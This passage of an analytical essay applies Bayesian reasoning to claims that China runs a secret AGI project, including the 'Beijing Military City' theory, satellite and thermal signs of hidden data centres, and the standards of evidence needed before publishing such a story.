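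Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, and these may not be. Suppose the institute has bought smuggled Nvidia chips. To avoid being caught, it would hide who owned the data centre, stop its staff publishing papers that mentioned their hardware, and keep staff out of countries where officials might question them. This ordinary motive would explain all three clues. After learning that the specialists had stopped publishing, the analyst should find the other two clues much less surprising, and might decide that together they multiply the odds by only 1.25 instead of 3. The three clues together would then multiply the odds by 5, and the probability would be about 5%.

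Export controls give many Chinese organisations this motive, so clues found in China are likely to share a cause. The most useful extra clue would be one that a chip smuggler would have no reason to leave, such as large state payments to the institute that no published programme explains.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is also evidence. Suppose observers would find a certain kind of project 70% of the time, and they look carefully and find nothing. If there were no project, they would certainly find nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3. A prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, falls to odds of 0.3 to 9, or about 3%.

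The 70% detection rate might be reasonable for a new gigawatt campus in open country, but it is much too high for a project that uses chips in a company's existing data centre. If observers would find only 10% of such projects, the same 10% prior would fall only to 9%. Someone who says "there is no evidence" of a secret project should therefore also say what kind of project the search could have found. The start date matters too, because a project that began six months ago has had little time to leave traces.

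### False alarms and missed detections

Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms but also causes people to miss real projects. For example, a newsroom might receive 100 tips about secret AI projects over several years, five of them true. Its reporters can run several independent checks, each of which confirms 80% of true tips and 20% of false ones.

| Checks a tip must pass | True stories published | False stories published | Share of stories that are true |
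|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| One | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| Two | 3.2 | 3.8 | 46% |
| Three | 2.6 | 0.8 | 77% |

Requiring a tip to pass three checks removes almost all the false stories, but it also makes the newsroom miss nearly half of the real projects. The improvement disappears if the checks share a weakness. For example, if all three consist of asking people who heard the rumour from the same former official, a tip that passes one will pass them all, and only 17% of the stories will be true.

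### The claim about Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* article *China builds huge wartime military command centre in Beijing* reported on a construction site about 30 km south-west of Beijing. According to Report.az's *China building huge new wartime military command center in Beijing* (2025), which relays the article, the site covers about 1,500 acres, and American intelligence believes it will become a wartime command centre at least ten times the size of the Pentagon. Military experts judged from satellite images that deep holes at the site would hold bunkers for China's military leaders. Some intelligence analysts nicknamed the project "Beijing Military City".

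Asia Times adds that the images showed at least 100 cranes and that guards turned the newspaper's reporters away. A local shopkeeper told them the site was a military area.

None of this concerns AI. That idea comes from Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a post for a newsletter about China and Russia. Webster suggests that the complex might "partially or even primarily" hide an AGI data centre, and gives several reasons:

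- The site is big enough, and could grow by absorbing a nearby golf course.
- A command centre justifies heavy security and gives the government a believable denial.
- Builders appear to be working underground, where satellites can't see.
- A nearby lake, Qinglong, could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.
- Training works best on one large campus, because signals between distant sites cause delays.

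Webster also writes that a "preliminary, non-specialist review" of possible signs found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex. The post's title is hedged with "may".

Most of the reasons show that the complex would suit a data centre, but do little to show that it contains one. A command centre would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so the likelihood ratios of those features are close to 1. The lake was there before construction began, so it is weak evidence too. The point about delays is a reason to build one big campus somewhere, but it applies equally to every other large site in China.

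The size comparison is also weak because Webster compares the Beijing site's 1,500 acres of land with the floor space of Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The floor space Meta announced is 4 million square feet, or about 92 acres, but the land covers about 2,250 acres, which makes Meta's site larger than the Beijing one.

Webster adds that a Chinese government committed to a covert AGI programme would conceal the evidence. That makes the lack of evidence less informative, which is a fair reason not to dismiss the idea, but it can't make such a programme more likely. Even if concealment were perfect, finding nothing would be just as likely with a programme as without one, a likelihood ratio of 1.

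A rough calculation suggests that the claim is far from probable. If there is a 5% chance that China has a secret AGI project, and a 10% chance that such a project would be at this complex, the prior for this site is 0.5%. The 10% is generous, even given the advantages Webster lists, because the project could also be on another base or in any of China's large data centres. If Webster's review had a 20% chance of detecting a real AI data centre, its failure to find one lowers the figure to 0.4%. Doubling both starting numbers would give about 1.6%.

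The number of news reports about the complex shouldn't raise these figures. Report.az, Asia Times and several other outlets repeat the *Financial Times*, so they count as one source. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) cites Renny Babiarz, a former government imagery analyst, but his comments were also made to the *Financial Times*. Babiarz thought the images suggested several underground facilities, possibly with passages between them.

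People who have offered other explanations haven't mentioned computing either. According to The Express Tribune's *China building world's largest military command centre to protect leaders*, experts think the complex may replace a Cold War command centre in Beijing's Western Hills. Asia Times quotes Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, who thinks the new complex looks more like an administrative headquarters or a large training base than a nuclear bunker. If Hsu is right, the underground space that Webster's idea needs may be smaller than the first reports suggested.

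### What would change the estimate

Better evidence would be features that an AGI data centre needs and a command centre doesn't. Both would have computers, generators and cooling equipment, so only equipment on the scale of the worked example, sized for roughly 200 MW, would distinguish them.

| Observation | With an AGI data centre | With only a command centre | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
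| A new substation for about 200 MW | Likely | Very unlikely | Raises it a lot |
| Long rows of cooling towers, or large pumping works at the lake | Likely | Very unlikely | Raises it a lot |
| A supplier mentions AI servers or liquid cooling for the site | Possible | Very unlikely | Raises it a lot |
| More tunnels and underground halls | Likely | Likely | Hardly any |
| Offices, barracks and parade grounds | Possible | Likely | Lowers it slightly |
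| Little heat from the finished site over a whole year | Very unlikely | Likely | Lowers it a lot |

Thermal images like SatVu's picture of the Rockdale bitcoin mine would be the most direct check, because they could show whether the complex was using that much electricity.

The lake would hide heat less well than Webster suggests. Teague and colleagues found that thermal detection of underwater data centres is likely to work only in very shallow or calm water, and a small lake is usually shallower and calmer than the sea. If the lake covered one square kilometre and the computers released 200 MW into it, each square metre would receive 200 watts. Water loses roughly 30 to 50 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms, so the lake would settle about 4 to 7°C above its normal temperature. Lakes around Beijing usually freeze in January, so a large patch of open water in a free Sentinel-2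 image from that month would be well worth investigating.

An observer should be more careful about treating a lack of large power lines as evidence against a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that aircraft carrier reactors can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and suggests that a state might generate substantial power covertly. A military base without a big substation could therefore still have enough electricity for a data centre, though the reactor's waste heat would add to the site's thermal signature. The survey also warns that sensors for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other digging.

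*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements could help reveal a hidden facility. For example, a Chinese firm that sold 70 large generators or several hundred cooling units to one military customer might mention the order to its investors.

All of these observations are more informative now than when Webster wrote. Construction began in mid-2024, so if the first phase included a data centre that took the usual 18 to 30 months, it would start running between about January 2026 and January 2027. An image showing no large cooling or electrical equipment at the end of 2026 is therefore much better evidence against a data centre there than the same image a year earlier.

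### Does China have a centralised AGI effort?

The wider dispute is over whether the Chinese state is directing a national drive for AGI at all. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025), Matthew Johnson argues that it is. He traces AGI from a research aim in the State Council's 2017 AI plan to an explicit goal of local and then national policy.

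The local evidence is the strongest part of this argument. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In 2023 the city published measures that called for exploring "new paths toward AGI" and pooling computing power from several clouds. The province of Anhui adopted a three-year plan for general AI and helped host a competition with more than 300 teams, in which some winners could get provincial subsidies.

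The national evidence needs more interpretation. The article treats a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, although Xi didn't use the term. It also reads the State Council's August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy as a commitment to "applied AGI". But much of the plan concerns AI agents, industrial software and public services, and most of it would make sense even if the government only wanted more productive factories.

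*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown's research centre CSET, describes AI projects in the city. In 2021 Huawei, a Wuhan development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". The following year Peking University set up an institute in the same zone to build a "social simulator", which models a large population and is meant to help officials govern. Its developers expect an AI that learns from a real city to become more general than one that learns only from text. China's national science foundation has included this kind of work in its funding guide for AGI research.

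Hannas and colleagues make a good case that Chinese state institutions take AGI seriously, but the hardware they describe is small. The AI computing centre that supports much of the Wuhan work reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual for Chinese AI centres, it equals about 400 H100s. The city as a whole was expecting 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s, which is less than a third of the number in the worked example. A team could do useful research with that, but it would be far below the scale of Astra's training run.

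BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, is also the chief scientist of the Peking University institute in Wuhan. According to CSET, Zhu told high-level state bodies that the AGI project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. This comparison is weak evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project, because the director of a state-funded institute has good reason to present its work to officials as vital. CSET also found that BIGAI had chosen not to build very large language models. It had recruited a strong but small team of about 30 top scientists from leading American and British universities.

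In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Qian replies that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Qian sees a movement that began among scientists and companies and is gradually gaining influence at the top. Many of these scientists think that AGI will need robots that learn from the physical world. Qian argues that this view suits China because its companies are short of chips but its manufacturing industry is large.

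Part of the disagreement is over one Chinese phrase, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or AGI. Qian thinks readers could safely take it to mean general-purpose AI in 2017, which weakens the Jamestown Foundation's claim of a continuous line from that year. But China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. This supports the Jamestown Foundation on where policy has gone, although Qian notes that the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out.

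Both accounts can be partly right, because scientists may persuade officials of an idea, who then organise work on it from above. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must act in the physical world, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025. To show that the effort had become centralised, an analyst would need evidence that the state was deciding who got chips and which models they should train, and policy documents and competitions don't provide it.

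Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lack the computing power and capital of their American rivals and have had to rely on better algorithms and engineering. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, also describes the chip shortage as real, though companies are adapting to it. If the state were concentrating chips in one project, the shortage should suddenly get worse for these companies, and some of them would probably complain. But a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take only about 6% of the roughly 1.8 million in China at the end of 2025, so other companies might not notice.

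### An open priority and a hidden project

All the evidence in this dispute was public. The city governments published their measures, Zhu's institute advertises its work, and Hannas and colleagues printed photographs of the Wuhan computing centres and named the road they stand on. Few people outside China had paid attention, mostly because they hadn't read the Chinese announcements.

An official AGI policy is still slight evidence for a hidden project, because it makes a motive more likely. If the chance that China would have such a policy is 95% with a hidden project and 80% without one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise a 5% prior to about 6%. New speeches and local plans shouldn't each count as another clue, since they all follow from the same policy.

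An outsider who found a defence contractor behind a Chinese data centre would also learn very little about a secret AGI project, because links to the military are common. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counted more than 250 AI data centres that Chinese organisations had built or announced. Of the 856 organisations involved, 88, or about one in ten, had documented ties to the military or the defence industry. Strider sells this kind of intelligence to companies, so it benefits from concern about such ties.

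Qian gives a reason to be wary of official language in general. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system, which feeds its own experience back into training, found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American researchers would recognise both as steps towards self-improving AI, but neither organisation described its work that way. A laboratory may avoid the word "AGI" without hiding anything, or use it often only to attract funding.

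As of December 2026, no public clue points clearly to a secret national AGI project in China. Smugglers have brought in enough chips for several large clusters, but commercial demand explains those sales. Huawei's campus at Horinger is big enough to matter, but local officials announced it. In the United States, the government's private dealings with AI companies over cryptography are better evidence of secret cooperation than anything in the Chinese record, though the NSA reportedly wanted that work to stop. Outsiders can be fairly confident that nobody has secretly built a new gigawatt site, but much less confident that no government is secretly using an existing company's chips.

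### Before publishing a claim

How sure a reporter should be depends on what a mistake would cost:

Minimum probability = harm of a false story ÷ (harm of a false story + benefit of a true one)

If a false story would do four times as much harm as a true one would do good, the minimum probability needed to publish is 80%. The analyst with the three independent clues had reached 11%, and would need more evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 33. Another photograph of the data centre is very unlikely to provide that, but a budget document, a court filing or a participant who could describe the work might.

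The reporter would need evidence connecting particular people or chips to state-directed work on general AI. Someone also has to test the best innocent explanation, preferably a person who knows the business, such as an engineer who designs cooling for bitcoin mines. The reporter needs to trace each supporting source's information to its origin, because three officials who read the same briefing count as one source. The government and any company involved should have a chance to answer, and readers should be able to see the images and the calculations. If the evidence of purpose is missing, the reporter can still publish the rest, for example, that a 200 MW data centre stands on a military base and nobody will say who uses it.

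A false report that a rival has a secret project could help cause the rival to start one. The commission that called for an American "Manhattan Project-like program" did so after studying the Chinese Communist Party's actions, according to The Washington Times (2025), and its only evidence was an openly stated priority. A widely believed report of a secret Chinese project would make the case much more urgent. If Washington responded with its own secret project, Chinese analysts might notice missing researchers and unexplained data centres, and advise their government to do the same. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the original Manhattan Project, although the German effort soon stalled.

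The press has helped spread a false alarm about a secret weapons programme before. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were for uranium centrifuges. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same morning, so it seemed to confirm the government's claim, although the information had come from officials. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy already thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets. The Institute for Science and International Security, which identified Natanz that December, published similar doubts within weeks. The United States invaded Iraq the following March, and its own investigators later concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.
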